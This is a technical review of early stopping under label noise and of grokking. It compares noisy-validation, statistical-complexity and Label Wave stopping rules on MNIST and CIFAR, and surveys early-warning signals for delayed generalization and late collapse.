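Networks tend to learn what their examples have in common before they memorize the exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomized. Validation accuracy peaked while the networks still misclassified much of their training data, then fell as they fit the random labels.

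Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to explain why networks fit correct labels before wrong ones. Each example pulls on the network with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network currently gives that example's label. Suppose 80 of 100 cat photographs are labeled "cat" and 20 are labeled "dog", and the network starts by giving each label a probability of 0.5. Every photograph then pulls with strength 0.5, so the correct labels pull towards "cat" with a total strength of 40 and the wrong ones pull towards "dog" with 10. The network therefore quickly learns what a cat looks like.

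The pulls from the correct and wrong labels balance once the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8. Each of the 80 correct labels then pulls with 0.2 and each of the 20 wrong ones with 0.8, for a total of 16 on each side. The network's general response to cats stops changing, but each wrong label still pulls four times as hard as each correct one. The network can fit a wrong label only by using details peculiar to that photograph, and if it has enough weights, it eventually does.

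Liu and colleagues prove that this happens even in a linear classifier trained on two clouds of points, with slightly fewer features than examples. The classifier first moves towards the correct boundary and gets better at predicting the true labels of the mislabeled points. Meanwhile, the correctly labeled points contribute less and less to the gradient, and the classifier eventually memorizes every wrong label.

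*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a similar theorem for a two-layer convolutional network. Each input has one patch that indicates the class and one patch of random background. At the end of the first stage of training, the network assigns every training example to its true class, even if its label is wrong, and test error is close to zero. By the time the training loss has converged, the network has fitted a fixed share of the wrong labels. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, test error is then at least 5%. This test is harsh because its inputs reuse backgrounds from the training set, so a network that has memorized those backgrounds is bound to make mistakes. Larger and deeper networks may behave differently, since Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's networks reached their best test error only after fitting every random label.

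The MNIST runs of Baygorrea and Gomes show both stages clearly. They replaced a share of the training labels with a wrong digit chosen at random, and these are averages over ten runs at each noise level:

| Wrong labels | Mislabeled images given their true digit, epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch by which 10% of wrong labels are memorized | Test accuracy, epoch 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
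| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 11.0 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 12.0 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 11.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 10.3 | 20.0% |

Even with 80% of labels wrong, the network at first predicts the true digit for most mislabeled images, because the true digit is still the most common label for its class (20%, against about 9% for each of the others). After 200 epochs, test accuracy has dropped almost to the share of correct labels, because the network has learned to reproduce the labeling errors and makes similar errors on new images.

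Bad labels are also easiest to find early in training. In the first ten epochs, a mislabeled image had a higher loss than a correctly labeled one in 97.7% to 99.9% of random pairs, depending on the noise level. With 80% wrong labels, that figure fell to 72% when Baygorrea and Gomes averaged the loss over 50 epochs, by which time the network had memorized many of the wrong labels.

### Validating against labels that are also wrong

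Choosing a checkpoint with a validation set in which 40% of the labels are wrong sounds hopeless, but it works if the errors are random enough. Suppose that a network's true accuracy is $a$ and that a fraction $\rho$ of the validation labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes. The network agrees with a validation label if both are right, or if both are wrong in the same way. Its measured accuracy is therefore

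$$a(1-\rho) + (1-a)\frac{\rho}{9} = \frac{\rho}{9} + a\left(1 - \frac{10\rho}{9}\right).$$

This rises with $a$ as long as $\rho$ is below 0.9, so on average the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the noisy labels also has the highest true accuracy.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a more general version. They assume that the chance of each labeling error depends only on the true class, and that within every class the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. A classifier that is always right then has the highest possible accuracy on the noisy labels, $1-\rho$. Baygorrea and Gomes broke the second assumption by making every training label wrong. Their network learned which digit each image was *not*, and its test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% that guessing would give. Validation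 labels with the same errors would have favored the worst checkpoints.

Noise does weaken the signal. By the formula above, one extra point of true accuracy raises the measured accuracy by 0.56 points when 40% of labels are wrong, but by only 0.11 points when 80% are. Chen and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 noisy examples, the true agreement with noisy labels is at most 4.8 points below the measured value, with 99% probability, and conclude that a small noisy validation set is reliable. At 80% noise, however, 4.8 points of agreement correspond to 43 points of true accuracy. The guarantee also applies to one classifier fixed in advance, whereas a stopping rule picks the winner among many checkpoints. (Evaluating all the checkpoints on the same images reduces the error considerably, as it does with clean labels.)

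The MNIST runs are consistent with this. With up to 60% of labels wrong, choosing the epoch by noisy validation accuracy lost at most 0.5 points of test accuracy, even with a validation set of 500 images. With 80% wrong, it lost 3.8 points with 500 validation images, 2.0 with 1,000 and 0.8 with 5,000.

This argument applies to accuracy but not to validation loss. A network that gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on every image is always right, but if 40% of the validation labels are wrong, its average cross-entropy is 2.73, because each wrong label contributes a loss of 6.8. A less confident network, which gives the true class 0.6 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes, has a loss of 1.55. Validation loss on noisy labels therefore rises as a network grows more confident, even if it makes no mistakes, so stopping when the loss rises would tend to end training too soon.

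Some researchers now report how well validation on noisy labels works. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) gives the test accuracy at the epoch with the best noisy validation accuracy. It also gives the usual figures, the best test accuracy and the average over the last few epochs, which nobody could obtain without the test set. *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning* (2025) extends the idea to satellite images that show several things but carry only one label each. It proves that a noisy ranking score levels off at the same moment as the clean one, assuming learning has nearly settled by then. The method starts correcting labels at that moment instead of stopping training.

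### Statistical complexity

Baygorrea and Gomes tested a rule that needs neither clean labels nor held-out data. It stops at the peak of statistical complexity, a quantity borrowed from physics. For a prediction that gives the $N$ classes probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the complexity is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1:

$$S = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_k p_k \ln p_k, \qquad D = \frac{N}{N-1}\sum_k \left(p_k - \frac1N\right)^2, \qquad C = S\,D .$$

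$S$ is the normalized entropy, which measures uncertainty. It is 1 when all classes are equally probable and 0 when one class has probability 1. $D$ is the squared distance from the uniform distribution, divided by its maximum, so it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

To find the maximum of $C$, suppose there are ten classes, the top class has probability $q$ and the other nine share the rest equally. The distance then simplifies to $D = \left(\frac{10q-1}{9}\right)^2$, which gives:

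| Top probability $q$ | Entropy $S$ | Distance $D$ | Complexity $C$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.50 | 0.778 | 0.198 | 0.154 |
| 0.60 | 0.674 | 0.309 | 0.208 |
| 0.70 | 0.552 | 0.444 | 0.245 |
| 0.76 | 0.468 | 0.538 | 0.252 |
| 0.80 | 0.408 | 0.605 | 0.247 |
| 0.90 | 0.237 | 0.790 | 0.187 |
| 0.99 | 0.034 | 0.978 | 0.033 |

The complexity is highest where a small increase in $q$ raises $D$ by the same proportion as it lowers $S$. The two rates are $\frac{20}{10q-1}$ for $D$ and $\frac{1}{S \ln 10}\ln\frac{9q}{1-q}$ for $S$. Both equal 3.05 at $q = 0.756$, where the complexity is 0.2519.

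For a given distance $D$, spreading the remainder evenly leaves the most entropy and so gives the highest complexity. An even split between two classes, for example, has $D = 0.444$, the same as $q = 0.7$ in the table, but its entropy is only 0.301, so its complexity is 0.134 instead of 0.245.

The rule averages $C$ over all training images after each epoch and picks the epoch with the highest average. Ideally, complexity peaks after the network has learned the shared pattern but before it becomes certain about individual labels.

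### How the peak rule did

The network has two hidden layers of 512 units, and Baygorrea and Gomes trained it for 200 epochs with Adam, a standard optimizer. They used noise levels from 0% to 80%, with ten random seeds at each. They split the 10,000 test images in half, drew the noisy validation sets from one half, and measured the loss in accuracy on the other. Every rule chose among the same checkpoints, all trained on the full training set, so the comparison measures timing alone and validation doesn't give up any training data. The table shows the selection gap in percentage points:

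| Rule | No wrong labels | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last epoch | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Training loss levels off | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Peak of complexity | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Accuracy on 1,000 noisy validation images | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

With 20% or 40% of labels wrong, the peak rule did about as well as noisy validation, and the small differences were not statistically significant. With 60% wrong, the rule lost 31 points, compared with 52 for the last epoch, and with 80% wrong it was hardly better than not stopping. On clean labels it stopped at the first epoch in every run and lost 1.9 points, more than any other rule in the table.

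Before the main runs, Baygorrea and Gomes wrote down ten hypotheses with criteria for success. One was that the peak rule would lose less accuracy than the better of the first two rules in the table. It did, by 16.3 points on average, because those two rules are so poor. They then added an unplanned comparison with noisy validation, and the peak rule lost decisively at high noise. Without that comparison, the result would have looked like a success for a label-free rule.

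### Why the peak comes at the wrong time

As noise increases, the peak of complexity moves later and the best epoch moves slightly earlier:

| Wrong labels | Peak of complexity (epoch) | Best test accuracy (epoch) | Average top probability at the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 109.1 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 3.7 | 5.6 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.61 |
| 60% | 19.8 | 4.1 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 31.8 | 3.1 | 0.61 |

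The definition of complexity helps to explain this. A network that has learned the digits perfectly and memorized nothing minimizes its training loss by matching the label frequencies. It gives the true digit a probability of $1-\rho$ and each other digit $\rho/9$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. The complexity of such a prediction is 0.247 at 20% noise, 0.208 at 40%, 0.096 at 60% and 0.012 at 80%.

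At 20% noise, the ideal network's complexity is almost at the maximum of 0.252, so complexity peaks at about the time the real network finishes learning the digits. At 80% noise, the ideal network's complexity is close to zero. The real network's complexity can rise towards the maximum only if it becomes much more certain of its training labels, which means memorizing the many wrong ones. With clean labels, the ideal network is certain, and the real one passes through the middle range of confidence within the first epoch, long before it stops improving.

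This reasoning doesn't fully explain the good result at 40% noise. Baygorrea and Gomes calculated when complexity would peak if the network were equally confident about every image. The calculated peak was at epoch 22 in the median run, when memorization is well under way, but the actual peak came at about epoch 6. A real network is already very confident about some images but not others. Both groups lie away from the maximum at 0.76, which lowers the average complexity and brings the peak forward. The rule's success at 40% noise therefore depended on how confidence happened to be distributed over the images, and there is no obvious reason to expect this to carry over to other networks.

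The peak also depends on the scale of the network's outputs. Multiplying all the raw outputs by a constant, as temperature scaling does, changes the confidence of every prediction but leaves the accuracy at each epoch the same. When Baygorrea and Gomes halved or doubled the outputs, the peak of complexity moved by a median of 1 to 21.5 epochs, depending on the noise level and the scale, while the epoch of best accuracy stayed the same. A rule that picks different epochs for networks with identical accuracy curves can't reliably find the most accurate checkpoint. Noisy validation accuracy doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the top class.

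Measuring the learned function's complexity directly would not necessarily do better. Arpit and colleagues tracked the share of images for which a tiny change in the pixels can change the predicted class. On held-out images, this share rose sharply as the network went from learning real patterns to memorizing random labels, then leveled off. Like the Lipschitz constant of a network's output, which keeps growing during training, it has no peak near the best epoch. On training images the share rose and then fell, but Arpit and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss, which keeps pushing training images away from the boundaries between classes even after the network classifies them correctly. A rule that stops at this peak would again be following the network's growing confidence.

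### Other data, other noise, other optimizers

One small network on MNIST is a narrow basis for conclusions, so Baygorrea and Gomes ran 280 more experiments with the same architecture. They tried Fashion-MNIST and several ways of training, including plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. They also tried pair-flip noise, in which every wrong label is the next class in order, so that a mislabeled 3 always becomes a 4. The gaps below are averages over the noise levels, which run from 20% to 80% for random errors and stop at 40% for pair flips:

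| Setting | Last epoch | Peak of complexity | 1,000 noisy validation images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, Adam (main runs) | 40.3 | 22.9 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, SGD | 39.8 | 25.7 | 0.7 |
| MNIST, Adam with weight decay | 39.5 | 23.6 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Adam | 35.7 | 18.9 | 1.2 |
| MNIST, pair flips | 18.2 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pair flips | 20.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The peak rule did much worse than validation in every setting. Under pair-flip noise, the network became confident so quickly that the peak came at epoch 1 or 2 at every noise level, and the rule stopped too early instead of too late.

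Pair flips also make validation harder, because all the wrong labels within a class name the same other class. When 40% of labels are flipped this way, a one-point gain in true accuracy raises accuracy on the noisy labels by only about 0.2 points, compared with 0.56 when the errors are spread over nine classes. This probably explains part of the 2.0-point gap on Fashion-MNIST.

Baygorrea and Gomes point out that they used a single architecture, two small datasets and artificial label noise. In real datasets, people mislabel ambiguous images more often than clear ones, and the theorem of Chen and colleagues doesn't cover errors that depend on the image. The failure of statistical complexity counts against stopping rules that depend on a network's confidence, but it doesn't show that every capacity measure would fail.

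### Label Wave

Label Wave, from Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, also needs no held-out data, and it works much better. It counts how many training images change their predicted class from one epoch to the next:

1. After each epoch, record the network's predicted class for every training image.
2. Count the images whose predicted class differs from that of the previous epoch.
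3. Average this count over the last $k$ epochs to smooth it.
4. Apply the usual patience procedure to this average, in place of validation loss.

If the counts are 9,000, 5,200, 4,100, 4,400, 4,900 and 5,300, a rule with no smoothing and a patience of three stops training after the sixth epoch and keeps the third checkpoint.

The signal tracks how predictions change over training, not how they vary with the input, so it is neither a capacity nor a smoothness measure. While a network learns the shared pattern, fewer of its predictions change in each epoch. When it starts to fit wrong labels in earnest, this also disturbs its predictions for correctly labeled images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the network could no longer classify more than half of the correctly labeled images consistently for eight epochs in a row. The number of changed predictions rises at about the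 same time as test error. Much later the number falls again, as the network finishes memorizing the training labels, so the rule has to stop at the *first* minimum.

Yuan and colleagues tested Label Wave mostly with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. When 20% to 80% of the labels had randomly spread errors, the checkpoint it chose was 0.25 to 0.93 percentage points less accurate than the best in the run. When the errors depended on the image, the gap was at most 0.88 points. On three large collections of clothing, food and web photographs, whose labels contain natural mistakes, the gap was 0.3 to 0.6 points. These figures are less precise than they look, because in two settings the chosen checkpoints have a higher average accuracy than the best ones (80.38% against 80.08% in one of them), which is impossible if both averages come from the same runs.

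They also compared Label Wave, which trains on all the data, with holding out part of the data for validation. In both tests, 40% of the labels were wrong:

| Held out for validation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 77.4% | 43.7% |
| 20% | 78.9% | 46.0% |
| 10% | 79.9% | 48.4% |
| 5% | 80.3% | 49.7% |
| None (Label Wave) | 81.6% | 51.0% |

On CIFAR-100, reducing the held-out share from 10% to 5% gained 1.3 points, and switching from there to Label Wave gained another 1.3. The extra training data could explain both gains. On CIFAR-10 the same two steps gained 0.4 and 1.3 points, so better timing may explain part of the second gain. Yuan and colleagues could have settled the question by retraining on all the data for the number of epochs that validation chose, but they did not. They did compare Label Wave with validation by computing both on the same subset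 of 250 to 16,000 images, and Label Wave's ranking of the checkpoints agreed better with their test accuracy.

Changing the loss can defend against wrong labels more effectively than stopping at the right moment. Liu and colleagues add a term that keeps the network's predictions close to those it made before it started memorizing. On the same CIFAR-10 task, this raised accuracy with Label Wave from 81.6% to 90.5% and reduced Label Wave's lead over stopping with a 5% validation set to 0.2 points.

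The MNIST study of Baygorrea and Gomes is an independent test of Label Wave, which they rewrote from its published description. Since all rules chose from the same checkpoints, the extra training data can't have helped it. With a patience of three, the selection gaps were:

| Rule | No wrong labels | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label Wave, no smoothing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
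| Label Wave, averaged over 3 epochs | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Label Wave, averaged over 5 epochs | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 noisy validation images | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Without smoothing, Label Wave matched noisy validation or did slightly better wherever there were wrong labels. The same was true in the extended runs. Label Wave's average gap was 0.3 to 0.9 points with random errors and 0.9 to 1.7 with pair flips. Changing the patience (3, 5 or 10) made no difference at noise levels from 20% to 80%, because the count rose clearly after its first minimum.

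The results depended on smoothing. Yuan and colleagues found that averaging over three epochs gave the strongest correlation between the count and test accuracy, but on MNIST the best epoch comes so early that averaging delays the stop past it. Baygorrea and Gomes chose the version without smoothing by comparing 16 label-free rules on five of the seeds, using clean labels that a practitioner would not have. On the other five seeds, that version lost 0.5 points on average, against 0.8 for noisy validation and 22.2 for the complexity peak. Choosing five-epoch smoothing in advance would have given worse results than validation at high noise.

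Label Wave depends on memorization disturbing the network's other predictions. Yuan and colleagues say that it doesn't apply to clean or nearly clean data, where the count may have no clear minimum, or to training with strong regularization, which can prevent the disturbance. On clean MNIST, its stopping epoch depended entirely on the patience (epoch 12, 19 or 37 for a patience of 3, 5 or 10), but this did little harm because accuracy was almost flat by then. Label Wave could do more harm in networks whose test error keeps falling until they have fitted every wrong label, because any early minimum in the count would stop training too soon. Neither study tested it on such a network.

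## Small tasks where generalization comes late

On a few small tasks, a network fits its training data early, stays at chance on new data for thousands of steps, and only then climbs to almost perfect accuracy. Researchers call this grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described in *Grokking*. Any rule that stops training when held-out performance stalls will miss nearly all of the later improvement.

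### A long plateau, then a jump

The data are tables of equations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 97, for example, 60 + 50 = 13. A small transformer (the type of network behind language models) trains on part of the table and is tested on the rest. Each number is an arbitrary symbol to the network, so memorizing the training entries doesn't help with the others.

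The table below gives the timeline of a division run by Power and colleagues and an addition run from *Exploring Grokking* (2024), both with a modulus of 97:

| Event | Division, trained on 50% of the table | Addition, trained on 30% of the table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network fits its training entries | before step 1,000 | about step 200 |
| Held-out accuracy takes off | about step 100,000 | about step 6,000 |
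| Held-out accuracy is near 100% | close to step 1,000,000 | step 9,100 |

Suppose early stopping checks held-out accuracy every 100 steps with a patience of 20 checks. Accuracy has no trend on the plateau, so training stops 2,000 steps after the last record unless a chance fluctuation sets a new one. The addition run stops around step 2,200 and the division run before step 3,000, when both networks have memorized their training entries and learned little else. Training past the plateau would take a patience of nearly 60 checks for addition and about 1,000 for division.

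Validation loss does even worse. In the division run it rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before falling again, an extreme case of epoch-wise double descent. The same patience rule would end training around step 2,100 and restore the weights from step 100, when the network had not yet fitted its training data.

Choosing the best checkpoint of a complete run is easy, because the late jump in held-out accuracy is obvious. It is harder to decide, before the jump, whether to keep training. Power and colleagues found that with 25–30% of a table of permutations, removing one percentage point of training data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the time by five to eight. On some operations, networks never generalized within the training budget, even with 95% of the table. In *Exploring Grokking*, the delay mostly disappeared with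 45% of the addition table, while with 15% there was no generalization in 25,000 epochs.

A useful warning sign would separate the runs that are about to generalize from the ones that never will. Both its lead time and its false alarm rate matter, where the false alarm rate is the share of runs that don't generalize in which the sign still appears. This rate is hard to measure because a run that hasn't generalized yet might do so with more training, as *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) points out.

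### ILDR: how far apart the classes are

The inter/intra-class distance ratio, or ILDR, measures how well a network's internal representations separate the possible answers. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, computes it from the second-to-last layer on up to 1,500 held-out examples:

1. Group the examples by correct answer, and find the center of each group.
2. Average the squared distances between the centers.
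3. Average the squared distances from the examples to their own centers.
4. Divide the result of step 2 by that of step 3.

If the centers are 4 units apart on this scale and the scatter is 8, ILDR is 0.5. If the centers move to 9 units apart and the scatter shrinks to 6, ILDR is 1.5. Golwala raises a flag when ILDR exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, a threshold chosen on one separate run.

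The main test used multiplication modulo 97, with 30% of the table for training and eight random seeds. The networks reached 95% held-out accuracy between steps 4,200 and 5,900. The flag came 500 to 1,300 steps earlier in all eight runs (950 on average). A drop in the length of the weight vector came 450 steps too late on average.

Golwala also stopped training a fixed 200 steps after the flag. In five runs, held-out accuracy at that point was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, so four of the five networks were far from finished. Golwala reports an average saving of 18.6% of the training steps, but this counts from the flag. Counted from the actual stopping point, the saving is about 14%.

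These accuracies also make the lead time less impressive. Chance accuracy is about 1%, so in most of these runs held-out accuracy was already climbing steeply 200 steps after the flag. Golwala measures the lead to 95% accuracy and doesn't compare ILDR with a rule that triggers as soon as held-out accuracy rises clearly above chance. ILDR uses held-out examples and their labels, so anyone who can compute ILDR can also use that simpler rule.

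The lead varied a lot between settings, though Golwala ran only one seed for each. It was 2,900 steps for division, 14,800 for composing permutations, and zero with 50% of the multiplication table. With 40% of the table, the flag came 500 steps late. No warning was possible in that run because the network reached 95% accuracy at step 3,000, when the rule takes its baseline. Golwala reports no false alarm rate because every ordinary run generalized. Cutting the step size to a tenth for 500 steps after the flag kept two of three networks from generalizing within 20,000 steps, so generalization is not inevitable once the flag appears.

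### The commutator defect: does the order of two steps matter?

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses a signal that needs only training data. Starting from the current weights, take one gradient step on batch $A$ and then one on batch $B$. Go back and take the steps in the opposite order. If the gradients don't change as the weights move, both orders lead to the same place. The distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the steps, is the "commutator defect":

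$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert \, \lVert \eta g_B \rVert} .$$

Here $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the two sets of final weights, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients at the starting point, and $\eta$ is the step size. Xu raises an alarm when the median of several such measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training.

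Xu treats the defect as a measure of the loss's curvature, but it isn't purely that. For small steps, the numerator is roughly $\eta^2$ times the curvature times the size of the gradient, and the denominator is $\eta^2$ times the gradient size squared. The defect therefore behaves like curvature divided by gradient size, and it can rise just because the gradients shrink, which they do once the network has fitted its training data. (With cross-entropy, curvature tends to shrink too, which works against this.)

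Xu tested the alarm on two tasks. SCAN requires translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and Dyck requires tracking how deeply nested each bracket in a string is:

| | SCAN | Dyck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 13 | 16 |
| Runs that grokked | 12 | 15 |
| Alarm before grokking | 11 | 15 (14 in Xu's summary) |
| Lead time in steps | 800 to 112,000 | 200 to 65,000 |

One SCAN run grokked without any alarm. In the slowest runs, the alarm came within the first 5% of the time to grokking. Xu fits a power law in which the lead, the number of steps between the alarm and grokking, grows faster than the time to grokking. For SCAN the lead is $0.149\,t^{1.18}$, where $t$ is the grokking step. This fit can't hold when $t$ is more than about 39,000, because the lead would then be longer than $t$.

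The alarm also gives little idea of how long to wait. In two SCAN runs with the same step size but different seeds, it came at step 1,500 both times, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

Xu reports no false positives in six control runs trained without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but the only evidence given is that none of the six grokked. A false positive is an alarm in a run that doesn't grok, so this doesn't show whether the alarm went off. In a companion paper on modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained networks on six operations. Four grokked, and the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps earlier. In the two that never grokked, the defect still grew 30- to 50-fold, far past the tenfold threshold. Xu concludes that growth in the defect is necessary for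 grokking but not sufficient.

### Detectors scored on runs that fail

Few studies count false alarms, and those that do report discouraging results. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) track the probabilities a network gives the correct answers on 100 training examples. They fit a simple linear model to the changes in these probabilities over a short window, and raise an alarm when the model's error exceeds ten times its baseline in two consecutive windows.

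In a test on 17 new runs, five grokked. The alarm went off in four of those five, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but also in six of the twelve that didn't grok, so most alarms were false. Halving the threshold and reacting to a single window caught all five but gave false alarms in eleven of the twelve. On another set of seeds, the original rule produced almost no alarms. The underlying score ranks runs well, with a 93% chance that a grokking run scores above a non-grokking one, but a practitioner needs a threshold, and the right one evidently changes between sets of runs.

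*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tried 63 combinations of measure, baseline window and threshold on a fully connected network. Only one, based on gradient size, gave an early warning in all 15 grokking runs and no alarm in five runs with random labels. Shortening its baseline window from 5,000 steps to 2,500 produced false alarms in all five random-label runs. One success in 63 attempts could easily be luck, and the paper calls the result exploratory. The effective rank of the first layer's weights, which is close to a capacity measure, usually changed thousands of steps after grokking.

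### Progress measures that need the answer

Some earlier research looked for hidden progress by analyzing a finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a progress measure as a number computed from a model's internals that changes smoothly while a mechanism forms. Researchers usually work out the mechanism at the end of training and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. That is reasonable for explaining grokking, but someone deciding whether to continue a run doesn't have the finished network yet.

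Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested whether such measures change before generalization on a different task, deciding whether two numbers from 0 to 47 are both even or both odd. One measure, the restricted loss that Neel Nanda and colleagues devised for modular addition, is the test loss of only the part of the network's output that follows the correct rule, so calculating it requires knowing the rule. In four clear cases of grokking, it plateaued for thousands of epochs and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. The distance of the weights from their starting values leveled off early, and the share of hidden activity that matched the rule rose only as the network generalized.

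*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes giving up on a network if its spectral entropy stops falling, on the grounds that it is then unlikely to grok. Spectral entropy describes how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over different directions. Lin and Wang did not test it, but the measures they did test stayed flat for most of the plateau in networks that went on to generalize, so a flat measure may be a poor reason to give up.

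Lin and Wang found an earlier sign of change. They raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalized. Early in the plateau, the effects had no clear order. From about 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% test accuracy, larger increases made it generalize sooner and larger decreases made it generalize later. Measuring each effect requires training the altered copy until it generalizes, and they trained 239,260 copies across three tasks. The method is therefore useful for studying grokking but not for deciding when to stop.

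### WeightWatcher and the late collapse

Training for long enough can also undo grokking. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST digits for 10 million steps, without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They also saw a collapse in modular addition. *Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a slower decline after the peak in another shallow network that had grokked.

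Prakash and Martin try to detect the collapse with WeightWatcher, a tool that examines only the weights. For a layer with weight matrix $W$ that has $N$ rows, it computes the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^\top W/N$, which show how strongly the layer amplifies different directions. In a random matrix, the eigenvalues stay below a sharp upper limit. Training usually stretches the largest ones into a long tail, and WeightWatcher fits a power law to it:

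$$\rho(\lambda) \sim \lambda^{-\alpha} .$$

The exponent $\alpha$ measures how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. When $\alpha = 4$, only an eighth as many eigenvalues exceed $2\lambda$ as exceed $\lambda$. When $\alpha = 2$, half as many do, so a few strong directions dominate the layer more. According to the theory behind the tool, values from 2 to about 5 or 6 are healthy and 2 is ideal. Higher values mean a layer is still close to random, and values below 2 mean it has overfitted.

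The averages for the MNIST network were:

| Layer | 100,000 steps (before grokking) | 1 million steps (peak accuracy) | 10 million steps (after collapse) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Both | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The exponent clearly distinguishes the peak from the collapse without using any data, which the length of the weight vector and three other measures did not do. But it is a poor stopping signal. Accuracy was best at an average exponent of 2.9, not 2, and the exponent fell below 2 just after the large drop in accuracy. In modular addition it rose instead, from about 2 at the peak to about 3.1 in one layer during the collapse. That is well inside the healthy range, so a rule that stops training when the exponent falls below 2 would have missed the collapse.

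Prakash and Martin consider a different signal stronger. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which should make it look random, and count the eigenvalues that still lie far above the limit for random matrices. These "correlation traps" were absent at 100,000 and one million steps. At 10 million steps, the first layer had 7.5 on average and the second had one. Traps also appeared with weight decay (two in the first layer and one in the second), although accuracy dropped only slightly. Because the traps appear at the onset of the collapse, they give little or no warning, and a held-out set would show the drop directly.

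Prakash and Martin acknowledge that well-trained models can have exponents far above 2 and that values near 2 don't guarantee good performance. They also found many layers with exponents below 2 in OpenAI's language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suggest that this may hurt the models unpredictably, but did not test this.

### How common is grokking?

The MNIST collapse took place under unusual conditions. The network started with weights eight times their normal size and trained for 10 million steps on 1,000 images, or two million epochs. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that most examples of grokking also arise under unusual conditions. It appears mainly on small algorithmic datasets, weakens as the dataset grows, and on other kinds of data usually requires greatly inflated starting weights. They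 report that attempts to find it in realistic settings have failed, and they don't consider it a practical concern in training frontier models. Plotting accuracy also makes the change look more sudden, since the loss often changes more gradually.

Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking Explained*, offer the best reason to doubt that grokking is only a curiosity. They produced it with dense data and little tuning by making some subgroups within each class rare in the training set but not in the test set, and did the same with clusters of MNIST digits. Rare subgroups are common in real data, so late generalization could in principle happen outside arithmetic tables. But they created the imbalance deliberately, so their experiments don't show how often such imbalance delays generalization in practice.

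Many runs fail to grok even on tasks that researchers choose because they show grokking. Lin and Wang screened 1,000 runs of their parity task, and only 177 reached 95% test accuracy within 10,000 epochs. If a detector with the same hit and false alarm rates as Wang, Ying and Kanamori's (80% and 50%) monitored such runs, about 26% of the runs with an alarm would generalize, compared with 18% of all runs and 8% of those without an alarm. This is only a rough estimate of how useful such a warning is at present, because it combines two different tasks and a handful of test runs.

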